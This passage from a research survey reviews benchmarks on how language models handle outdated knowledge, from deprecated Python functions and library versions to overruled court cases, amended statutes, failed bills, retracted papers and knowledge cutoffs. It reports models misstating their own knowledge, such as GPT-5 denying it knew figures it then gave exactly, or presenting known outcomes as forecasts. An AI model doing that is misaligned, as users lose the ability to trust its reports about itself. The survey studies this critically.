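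The objection is right that a count of deprecated calls measures advice that will age badly, only some of which fails today. To find out how much of it fails, a researcher has to specify a version and run the code.

### Completing code that somebody else began

The often-quoted figure that models use deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time comes from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. In that 2024 paper, Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries: NumPy, Pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers. In one pair, PyTorch 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Less than two years earlier, `torch.lstsq` had itself replaced `torch.gels`.

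They then searched public code and found 9,022 "outdated" functions containing the old call from a pair and 19,103 "up-to-date" ones containing the new call. They cut each function off just before the line with the call and had seven models write the next line. All seven models are now old, and six have fewer than eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

The table gives the results in percentages. The last three columns cover only the completions that used the old or the new function.

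| Model | Completions using either function | Deprecated, after outdated code | Deprecated, after up-to-date code | Deprecated, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 24.9 |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8 | 89.6 | 11.3 | 32.6 |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0 | 69.7 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3 | 79.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4 | 86.9 | 12.1 | 34.2 |
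| GPT-3.5 | 13.2 | 85.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 |

GPT-3.5's overall rate of 37% excludes the completions that did something else entirely, which were the majority. It wrote the deprecated function in only about 5% of all its completions. The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Roughly a third of them came from outdated code, and if half had, the rate would have been about 49%.

The two middle columns are more informative. The models mostly matched the code they were given, using the old function after old code and the new function after new code. This isn't always a mistake, because a programmer whose code looks old may well have an old version installed, like the person with version 1 of the charting library. Wang and colleagues didn't specify a version, although the code in a function sometimes indicates one. The function they print as an example checks that PyTorch is at least version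 1.9.0.

The 9% to 18% rate of deprecated calls after up-to-date code is better evidence of bad advice. In these cases, the original programmer had used the replacement, so it presumably existed in their version, but the model wrote the deprecated function anyway. Some of those calls would still have worked, though, and Wang and colleagues didn't run them.

They give two main causes. The training data probably contains both the old and the new function, because public code does, and the model gets no information about the deprecation when it answers. For the six models whose weights they could download, they also calculated the probability each model gave to each function's name. The old name was significantly more probable after outdated code, and the new name after up-to-date code, as one would expect from training that rewards predicting the next token.

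The surrounding code helps models less when a library moves a function without changing how people use it. PyTorch moved many of its linear algebra functions to a new location but kept their arguments the same, and models chose the deprecated PyTorch function about 50% to 70% of the time. For NumPy and scikit-learn, the rate was generally around 20% or lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the code around the old and new calls overlaps, but Seaborn doesn't fit this pattern well. It had the least overlap of the eight libraries, yet its rates were 20% to 60%.

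They also tried two repairs on cases where a model had written the deprecated function after up-to-date code. One, called ReplaceAPI, finds the deprecated name in the model's output, deletes it and everything after it, inserts the new name, and lets the model finish the line. This put the new function in place in 85% to almost 100% of cases, but only 31% to 48% of the finished lines matched the original programmer's. Some of the others may have worked too, but some were clearly broken. For example, after ReplaceAPI inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one CodeGen model added to the name and produced the wrong call, `tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def`.

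The other repair, InsertPrompt, adds a comment to the code telling the model to use the replacement. It worked in 26% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Unlike ReplaceAPI, it can be used with models such as GPT-3.5, whose word-by-word output outsiders can't control.

Both repairs need a list of deprecated functions and their replacements, so the model doesn't have to keep track of each function's status. Both would also break working code for someone on version 1. The same concern applies to *unlearning*, training meant to make a model stop producing something, because a model that can no longer write `draw_line` can't help people who need it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applies unlearning to deprecated functions. In *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026) combine it with training that promotes the replacement, and report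 fewer deprecated calls and more correct replacements.

### Following a change described in the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested models without telling them about deprecations, but Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, included this information in the prompt. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023: 45 deprecations or removals, 128 modifications (such as a renamed parameter) and 97 new functions. They chose 11 models with earlier knowledge cutoffs, so that the models would have to rely on the prompt. The models were GPT-4o mini and various sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on the output of R1).

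Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the updated function. One version of the prompt contained only a description of the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram`. Another version added the function's full documentation. In a third, the model also reasoned step by step and checked its code against a list before answering. The checks were whether the old function was absent, whether the new one had all its required parameters, and whether any arguments were invented.

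Ashik and colleagues measured whether each program *adopted* the change, meaning that it made at least some attempt to use the updated function. They also measured the *executable rate*, which is, among programs that adopted the change, the share that ran in the correct version of the library.

This restriction keeps programs that ignore the change but still run from counting as successes. For example, GPT-4o mini was asked to demonstrate `numpy.unique_values`, which was new in NumPy 2.0.0. It called the older `numpy.unique` instead and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. But the restriction also makes the executable rate overstate the model's overall performance, so the last column below gives the share of all 2,970 programs that both adopted the change and ran, calculated from the published counts.

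| What the model had | Adopted the change | Ran, among those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | about 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | about 58% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning and self-checking | about 95% | about 74% | about 67% |

(The middle columns average the three kinds of change equally, so multiplying them doesn't give exactly the last column.)

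Documentation helped most. Ashik and colleagues report an 11.33% gain from reasoning and self-checking. This is a relative gain, equal to about seven and a half percentage points, and most of it came from the checking. The check did not involve running code, so the models must have recognised some mistakes on rereading that they had not avoided while writing.

Documentation didn't always help. When CodeLlama 13B received it for modified functions, the share of its programs that ran fell from 42% to 14%, then rose to 64% with self-checking. Modifications were also the hardest kind of change overall. With documentation, models adopted 87% of them, and 58% of those programs ran. One likely reason is that a modified function keeps its name, so the model has no cue in the name that the parameters it learned are out of date.

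After this help, 195 programs still hadn't adopted the change. The model had ignored the change in 42.1% of them, used only the old function or form in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. Most of these failures involved modified functions. When models failed to adopt a new function, they usually invented a different one.

Another 781 programs adopted the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and wrong assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16%. Another 47.9% had nothing to do with the update, and many of those were ordinary syntax errors. A language model sorted the failures into these categories, and people who checked 50 of them agreed with its choice on 45.

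Only three of the 195 failures to adopt involved a deprecation or removal. Even small models from 2023 and 2024 could follow a notice in the prompt to use another function in place of one that was gone. This test was easy, though, because the prompt also included an instruction to write an example using the replacement. A more realistic test would put the notice in a long document and ask an ordinary programming question.

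### Writing for a version the user names

A model that has read about several versions of a library also has to distinguish between them. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, tested this with 328 Python problems covering 26 libraries. Each prompt names a version, and tests run the model's code in exactly that version. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, before most of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the cutoff is a less likely explanation for errors here than in Ashik and colleagues' study.

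The best models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt, even though the prompt named the version the code had to work in. Problems that depended on a newly added feature were the hardest.

Some failures are coding errors unrelated to a function's status. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both failed a problem that asks for the logarithm of a probability using PyTorch 1.9. Gemini called a method, `log_cdf`, that PyTorch's object doesn't have, though similar objects in other libraries do. Claude used functions that exist, but combined them in a way that breaks down for large negative numbers.

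The tests can also reject code that the library still accepts. In another problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a violin plot with seaborn 0.13.0 and used the deprecated parameter `bw`. The answer failed because the test prohibited `bw`. This is the case of the programmer with version 2, and Misra and colleagues score it the same as a call that crashes.

Documentation helped here too, but the models still failed often. Misra and colleagues built a search system that gave the model the three most relevant documents for each problem. GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet did best with 59.4%. The search found only about half of the documents the problems required, so some of the remaining failures are due to the search system.

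Web search can also leave a model unsure whether something exists. Misra and colleagues describe a coding assistant called Zencoder, which had to calculate a Bessel function (a standard function in physics) in PyTorch 1.10. The instructions said to use PyTorch's own version if this release had one, and otherwise to use another library. PyTorch 1.10 did have one, `torch.special.i0`. The assistant searched the web three times, found nothing that confirmed this, and wrote the function itself. For large values it used a standard approximation:

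I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx)

At x = 20 this is off by about 0.6%, hundreds of times more than the test allowed. The assistant never claimed that the function was missing, but it acted as if it were, and the result was much the same as if it had relied on outdated knowledge to deny that the function existed. A general web page about PyTorch may not list the release that added a function. Running one line of code in PyTorch 1.10 would have shown whether that release had it.

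Another way to avoid this gap is to search the installed library. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, retrieve passages from the source code of the exact version a project uses. They tested this on 316 programming tasks, each with an older and a newer set of library versions, and report that it beat retrieving official documentation. Source code has an advantage over documentation for checking a function's status, because documentation may still describe a function that has been removed. But source code isn't a perfect guide, as the SciPy and Gensim examples show.

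### Letting the model choose the version

Programmers often have no library version in mind and accept whatever the model suggests. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the versions chosen by ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and asked each model to write code and put a version number of its own choosing beside every library it used.

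The models chose old versions. The median version they chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff, and about 16 months before it for GPT-5.4. They also tended to choose the same few popular releases. The library `requests` has had more than 50 releases, but when the models gave a version for it, 75% of the time they chose 2.31.0. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that older versions appear in far more documentation and code than recent ones, so they are more common in training data.

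The longest lags may be unreliable, because six of the ten cutoff dates come from the models' own answers. The 31-month lag is for Qwen3.5, whose self-reported cutoff was January 2026, one month before its release. Six models named NumPy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, after their supposed cutoffs. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models guessed the next version number, but some may have had more recent training data than their self-reported cutoffs suggest.

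Choosing an old version can be reasonable, since old code may need it, but the version has to be compatible with the rest of the software. About 11% of the version numbers didn't match any published release. Many real versions wouldn't install on Python 3.12, in some cases because they needed distutils. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 91% of programs passed an installation and consistency check on Python 3.10, but only 34% passed on Python 3.12, because the model had combined older libraries with a newer version of Python.

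To find out whether the code or the version was at fault, Wang, Wu and colleagues kept the code unchanged and tried nearby releases of the libraries that wouldn't install. This fixed 17% to 55% of the failed installations they tried, depending on the model. In another experiment, they gave the models suitable version numbers in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests on a separate set of programming tasks.

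| Model | Model chooses the versions | Prompt supplies the versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 52.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much better at writing the code than at naming a version for it. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from having its version choices replaced, because they usually installed. Some leading models from early 2026 therefore still had trouble naming versions, but at least one had largely avoided the problem.

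A version can also be found to have security flaws after its release. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included at least one version with a publicly catalogued flaw. For every model, most of these flaws had become public before its stated cutoff. Asking the models to avoid versions with known flaws made almost no difference. Avoiding them was hard because 95% of the flawed versions had no clean release in the same major series. But better choices were available, since supplying version numbers sharply reduced the problem. The models may have been trained on reports of a flaw but been unable to connect it to a version number like 2.31.0 when writing that number.

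### What running the code repairs

Many assistants now work as *agents*, which act in several steps and can use tools, including a *sandbox* for running code safely. An agent that calls `draw_line` on version 3 gets an error message and can try something else, even if its training data included nothing about the removal.

Misra and colleagues measured how much this helps by showing models the error from one simple test when they failed a problem, then letting them try again. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 44% to 68%, and most other models gained between 10 and 25 percentage points. The researchers also built agents from three models and three web search tools, with and without a sandbox. The sandbox improved eight of the nine combinations, including GPT-4o with one of the search tools, which rose from 25% to 50%. The ninth, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a different search tool, lost two points.

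These models are from 2024 and early 2025. More recent agents are better at reading errors and trying alternatives, so removed functions probably cause them much less trouble. The method's limits depend less on the model's ability than on what running a program can reveal.

Running the code catches calls to removed functions and to functions that the installed version doesn't have yet, because both fail. It also catches misspelled parameters and libraries that can't be installed together.

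Running the code does little to catch deprecated functions, because they still run normally. Python libraries often issue a warning, but Python hides many deprecation warnings by default, and an agent whose tests have passed has little reason to look for them. If the agent sees the warning, it may learn about a planned removal. Otherwise it can deliver code that breaks at the next upgrade.

Tests can also miss a change in what a function does. If version 3 of the charting library measured line widths in different units, the old code would still run but draw lines of the wrong width. Only a test that examined the drawing would detect this. In Misra and colleagues' results, scores also depended on the tests used. The models saw the errors from one simple test but were scored on a larger hidden set, and retrying helped more on the test they could see. For GPT-4.1 mini, retrying widened the gap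 between the two scores from about 6 points to 11.

A successful run also doesn't show that a better function has become available. A program that uses `numpy.unique` works, so the agent has no reason to look for `numpy.unique_values`. The same is true when the agent writes its own function because it doesn't know the library has one.

Finally, the result applies only to the version in the sandbox. An agent that tests `line` on version 2 and gives the code to someone on version 1 has tested the wrong version. It still needs to know which version the user has installed, or ask.

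An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model keeps track of status. The agent may have remembered that `draw_line` had been removed, or it may have tried the function and read the error. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to record the first call the agent wrote, before it ran anything.

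## Tests against public records: overruled cases, retracted papers and dated facts

A program fails when it calls a removed function, but no error message appears when a legal argument relies on an overruled case or an essay cites a retracted paper. The old ruling stays in databases with its original wording, and readers can learn its present status only from a later document. Courts, parliaments and journals keep dated records of these changes, which researchers can use to check models' answers.

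### Overruled cases, with the opinion supplied

A US court *overrules* an earlier decision when it declares that courts should no longer follow it as binding precedent. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise this from the opinion, the court's written explanation of its decision. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, each an overruled decision and the later case that overruled it. The pairs came from an official list, which includes a pair only if a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling the earlier decision.

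Five models received the full text of the later opinion, which had a median length of about 17,600 words. They had three tasks:

- Name the case or cases that the later case overruled.
- Answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer is always "true".
- Answer the same question with the two cases swapped. The right answer is always "false", because a court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet.

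The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.19 | 75.42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.31 | 42.37 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.47 | 6.36 | 62.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85 | 11.86 | 91.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.12 | 1.27 | 97.46 |

An answer that named only one of two overruled cases counted as a failure. Models also picked cases that the opinion only mentioned, and some named cases that weren't in the opinion at all. When asked what the Court had overruled in a 1914 decision, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925.

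Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that models apply simple chronological logic without understanding the opinions. The design can't show this, because every question within a task has the same right answer. A program that always answered "false" would score 0% on confirming and 100% on rejecting. Qwen3's scores are very close to those, so its 97% on rejecting isn't evidence that it understood anything about the cases.

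Comparing how often a model answered "true" in the two tasks is more informative. GPT-5 answered "true" for 75% of the real overrulings and none of the swapped ones, a gap of 75 points. The gap was 42 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about zero for Qwen3. Even a large gap doesn't show that a model found the right passage, since the years in the prompt alone rule out the swapped version. A better control would ask about an earlier case that the opinion cites with approval. The dates would then allow either answer, so the model would have to read the opinion to choose.

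The option to answer "unknown" also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 131 of the 236 real overrulings. It confirmed only 100, although it had correctly named the overruled case in 173 when asked an open question, so it failed to confirm at least 73 that it could name. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times and "false" 55 times. The "false" answers are more dangerous because a lawyer who gets "unknown" will probably look the case up, while one who gets "false" may go on citing it.

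Accuracy was lower for older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82% of decisions from 1954 onward, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so its figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to old-fashioned legal language and citation styles. Memory could also explain part of the decline, because a model that has read many discussions of a famous modern overruling can name the case without finding the passage. Asking the same questions without the opinion would help separate the two explanations.

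### Overruled cases, from memory

The best-known closed-book test used models that are now very old. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, gave four models the names of 279 overruled Supreme Court cases and asked what year the Court overruled each one. They also asked the same question about 1,000 cases that the Court had never overruled, where the right response was to reject the premise or decline to answer.

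| Model | Wrong about a real overruling | Accepted a false overruling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 85.8% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.2% | 2.7% |

A single column gives a badly misleading picture of both models. Llama 2 scores very well in the last column only because it rejected nearly every premise, including true ones. PaLM 2 supplied a year for every case, so even when the Court really had overruled a case, the year PaLM 2 gave is not evidence that it knew the case's status.

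The first column also overstates how often models were wrong about status. Dahl and colleagues accepted only the exact year, so a model that was off by one year failed even though it correctly treated the case as overruled. On the other hand, the question revealed that the case had been overruled, whereas lawyers more often ask what the law is and expect the model to leave out anything that no longer applies.

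### Statutes in force on a particular day

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this more natural kind of question on German statutes. They had a model write short legal cases based on provisions that the legislature had changed. Legal experts kept 312 of the 697 questions, discarding those where the old and new rules led to the same result.

In one case, a tenant emails the landlord on 20 February 2025 to object to the termination of a lease, and the landlord replies that the objection needs a handwritten signature. That was true until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 the German Civil Code has required only "text form", which includes email.

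The 115 questions of this kind concern changes made after November 2024, later than the training data of the two models tested. The models answered from memory, with web search, or with a retrieval system that Prior and colleagues built. Their system extracts the date from the question, discards every version of a provision that wasn't in force on that date, and searches what remains. The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome and the percentage that applied the right version of the law.

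| Model and source of information | Correct outcome | Right version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, memory | 40 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, date-filtered retrieval | 83 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date-filtered retrieval | 87 | 70 |

Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would be right about half the time. Both models did worse than that from memory. This would be expected if they confidently applied the old rule, because the experts had kept only cases where that rule gives the wrong result.

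The knowledge cutoff explains why the models lacked information about the new rules, but not their confidence. The questions contained dates later than the training data, a sign that the law might have changed, and the prompt told the models to decline if they had too little information. GPT-5.1 never declined, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

Prior and colleagues also wrote questions in which an older version of the law applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood test on a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, because the exception for traffic offences came into force only that August. A model that applies the exception to the March case treats it as already in force. The models in this test were newer. Answering from memory, GPT-5.2 got 50% of the 113 single-provision questions right, DeepSeek V3.2 got 37% and Claude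 Opus 4.5 got 35%. Their training cutoffs don't explain the errors, since the relevant law was years old.

Date-filtered retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.5 to about 80% and GPT-5.2 to 73%. Web search helped Claude but left GPT-5.2 at 47%. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases dated after October 2014 than on older ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current text of a statute. Prior and colleagues found no significant gap without web search, so the gap may come more from the search results than from the models.

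The date filter works because a program, not the model, decides which law was in force. The program needs a database with every version of every provision and the dates each applied. Prior and colleagues got theirs from a privately run website because Germany has no official machine-readable database of this kind.

Some changes are much harder to record than a dated amendment. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes test questions on *implicit repeal*, in which a later law replaces an earlier one without mentioning it, often by setting a new threshold. Neither law contains a status marker. Even an explicit amendment may be only an instruction to replace some words in another document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models had to produce the updated text of a statute from such instructions. They got it exactly right for 50% of single amendments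 and 21% of chains of amendments.

The tests can also become outdated. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test on Korean law, points out that most legal benchmarks treat the governing rule as fixed and measure only how well a model applies it. In an example from *NitiBench+* (2026), which covers Thai law, 2.3% of a benchmark's citations were out of date after two years, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. If nobody updates the answer key, a model that correctly applies the new law is marked wrong.

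### Bills that never became law

According to *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016), only 4.3% of bills introduced in the US House of Representatives and 2.5% of those introduced in the Senate become law. A bill is easy to mistake for a law because its drafters write it in the words that would take effect if it passed.

The largest relevant experiment addressed a different question: whether economists can trust a model's predictions about events that its training data may already cover. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced between 1973 and 2016 and asked it to predict whether each would pass the House or the Senate.

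| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that passed | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o's accuracy | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "fails" | 92.6% | 94.0% |
| Share of passed bills that GPT-4o identified | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Share of failed bills that it predicted would pass | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Ludwig and colleagues treat GPT-4o's high accuracy as a sign that it had seen the bills in training, though a program that always predicted failure would have been more accurate. GPT-4o identified about 147 of the 740 bills that passed the House and wrongly predicted that about 287 others would pass, so only about a third of its predictions of success were right.

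Their better evidence is that GPT-4o had memorised some of the descriptions, since it completed 344 of them word for word when given the first half. The model may therefore have memorised what many bills proposed but not what happened to them. Comparing its answers with the outcomes of those 344 bills would test this directly. The prompt should also ask whether the bill passed, because a model asked for a prediction may judge how promising the bill looks.

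*DeepParliament* (2022) labels Indian bills as passed, negatived (voted down), lapsed, removed or withdrawn. It uses these labels to train models to predict a bill's fate from its text, but they would also suit a more detailed test of memory. Vetoed bills would be a particularly hard case, because newspapers reported that both chambers had passed them. There doesn't seem to be a systematic test of whether models correctly classify vetoed bills as not having become law.

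### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers to withdraw them from the scientific record, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. A 2025 study by Thelwall and four colleagues suggested that models might never take a retraction into account when asked about a paper, but it left open whether they lacked the information or had it and didn't use it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models can identify retracted papers.

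Thelwall chose 161 retracted papers that had received much attention online, to maximize the chance that the models' training data included discussion of them. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Each model had to classify a paper as retracted or not from its title and abstract, without web access.

| Model | Retracted papers recognised |
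|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

Thelwall also asked about 34,070 papers in eight journals, almost none of them retracted. The overruling study lacked this check. A model that called papers retracted indiscriminately would have raised many false alarms, but the models raised only 28 in almost 49,000 usable answers based on titles and abstracts. All three recognised the same 14 retracted papers, whereas if they had guessed independently at their individual rates, they would be expected to match on fewer than one. So the models had learned something about retractions, though not much, and the reasons they gave were usually wrong at least in part.

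The models may still have been trained on text about the other retractions. Copies of a paper downloaded before its retraction stay in archives, and Thelwall notes that Wikipedia articles may continue to rely on the paper. The retraction notice is often a separate short page. A model's training data could therefore contain a paper's findings in hundreds of places and the retraction in only a few. If the model then presents the findings as sound, the notice may have been missing from its training data, the model may not have retained it, or it may have retained the notice without connecting it to the findings. Only a researcher who can search the training data can tell whether the notice was there.

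The prompt introduced a similar problem, because the title and abstract were themselves a copy of the paper without a retraction notice. When models denied a retraction, they often explained that nothing in the provided text indicated one. They seem to have answered from the text alone and not from memory. Three of the retracted papers happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the three models got eight of the nine answers right. The sample is tiny, but the contrast with 12% to 18% is what one would expect if models use a marker in the prompt much more reliably than one they have to remember.

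A better test would leave out the abstract and include questions about the subject, such as whether anyone has demonstrated superconductivity near room temperature. Graders could then check whether the answer relies on a retracted paper and, if so, whether it mentions the retraction. The answer key would need care, because a retracted finding can still turn out to be true.

### Facts with dates attached

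Most facts, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for, go out of date without anything like a retraction notice. Researchers test whether models match such facts to the right dates by using fill-in questions that include a date. The best-known set is TempLAMA, which Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues published in 2022. A question in this style might be "In 2010, the president of France was ___", where the answer is Nicolas Sarkozy. The answer changes to François Hollande for 2015 and Emmanuel Macron for 2020. A model that answers "Macron" for all three years can produce the latest fact but doesn't match facts to dates.

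When people ask a question without giving a date, they usually mean "now". FreshQA, published by Tu Vu and colleagues in 2023, includes such questions. Their answers change at different speeds, so the answer key needs regular updates. FreshQA also includes questions with false premises, and Dahl and colleagues later used false-premise questions about overrulings.

To interpret a wrong answer, it helps to know when the model's information ends, but a model may not have a single cutoff. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues investigated this in *Dated Data* (2024) by giving models successive versions of the same documents. They measured *perplexity*, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

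perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of its average loss per token, the same loss used in pretraining. If a model has lower perplexity on the 2021 version of an encyclopedia article than on the 2023 version, its effective cutoff for that encyclopedia is closer to 2021, whatever its developer has stated. Cutoffs can differ between sources because a web crawl from 2023 also collects many old copies of pages, and deduplication software often misses copies that differ slightly. A model might therefore have been trained on news of a product launch but mostly on an older version of the product's manual.

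### What models claim to know

Models also can't reliably tell where their knowledge ends. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one task, the model picked the right value from a short list. In another, it also had to state whether it knew the value or was guessing.

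Repeating last month's figure would often have been right, so Qian and colleagues measured knowledge only on the numerical facts where it would be wrong. They also adjusted the scoring of Federal Reserve decisions, because rates stay unchanged in 78% of months. After these corrections, guessing would score about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
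| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |

GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as a "guess". The gap between how often it was right and how often it answered that it knew was widest for share prices, at 59% and 5%.

Some of these denials are reasonable. A person might recognise the right figure in a list and still honestly say they don't know it. GPT-5's answers were also right far more often (95%) when it claimed to know. But its denials don't reliably show that it lacks the information. For facts within its measured period of knowledge, its answers were right 75% of the time even when it denied knowing, compared with 33% for later facts.

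Llama 3.3 made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but its claimed knowledge extended to early 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. For GPT-5, the measured cutoff, the official cutoff and the end of claimed knowledge all fell in the same quarter. These measurements cover only financial facts, so the dates could differ for other subjects.

Qian and colleagues also told models to assume that the current date was just before the period in question. The share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, so the instruction altered how it described its answers rather than which answers it gave. A model can present something that has already happened as a forecast, which misstates its reality status even if the number is right.

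A stated cutoff can have a similar effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its official cutoff, and warns that a model's real knowledge can extend a few months past the official date. When the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact tested ChatGPT in 2023, the model mentioned its September 2021 cutoff in almost every response and sometimes used it as a reason not to judge claims about earlier events. ChatGPT also misjudged a claim about the RESTRICT Act, a new bill in Congress, because it had no information about it.

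A test should score "I have no information after September 2021" differently from "There is no such bill." The first is a true statement about the model. The second is an outdated denial, and the model has no basis for it if the bill could have appeared after its cutoff.

Supplying documents can prevent outdated denials, but it can also cause errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

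### A plan whose date has passed

Suppose a company's web page, last updated in 2024, contains the sentence "The product will launch in 2025", and someone asks about the product on 1 July 2026. To answer well, a model has to account for 2025 being over, and it may fail to if it treats the last year in its training data as the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests for this behavior with prompts that give a month and a day of the week but leave the year blank.

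A reader who knows the date still has to estimate what happened. Suppose that, of products announced this way, 50% launch on time, 30% launch late and 20% never launch. Suppose also that half of the late ones are out by 1 July 2026. (All these rates are invented.) The probability that the product has launched is then:

0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.65

Of the remaining 35%, 15 points are products that are still coming and 20 are cancelled ones. The obvious short answers all carry a substantial risk of error:

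| Answer given on 1 July 2026 | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| "It launched in 2025" | 50% |
| "It has launched" | 65% |
| "It hasn't launched" | 35% |
| "It hasn't launched yet, but it will" | 15% |

If the reader searches for news of a launch and finds nothing, the estimate should fall sharply. Suppose the search would find 90% of launches and never reports one that didn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the product has launched becomes:

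(0.65 × 0.10) / (0.65 × 0.10 + 0.35) ≈ 0.16

A model that merely fails to remember a launch has much weaker evidence. Suppose its training data ends on 31 December 2025 and it would recall one in five of the launches that happened by then, which is about as well as GPT OSS did with retractions. Its silence rules out only a fifth of the on-time launches and none of the late ones:

(0.50 × 0.80 + 0.15) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.35) ≈ 0.61

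The estimate has barely moved from 65%, and it wouldn't have moved at all if the training data had ended in 2024. If a model denies that something launched because its training data has no record of the launch, the denial is therefore likely to be outdated.

The right default assumption about whether a plan was carried out also depends on the kind of plan. A change that Python's Steering Council has accepted will probably ship, though perhaps a week late. A bill newly introduced in the House has about a 4% chance of becoming law, so a sensible default is that it probably never passed. Sentences describing the two plans may look much the same, so a model has to identify the kind of document to choose the right default.

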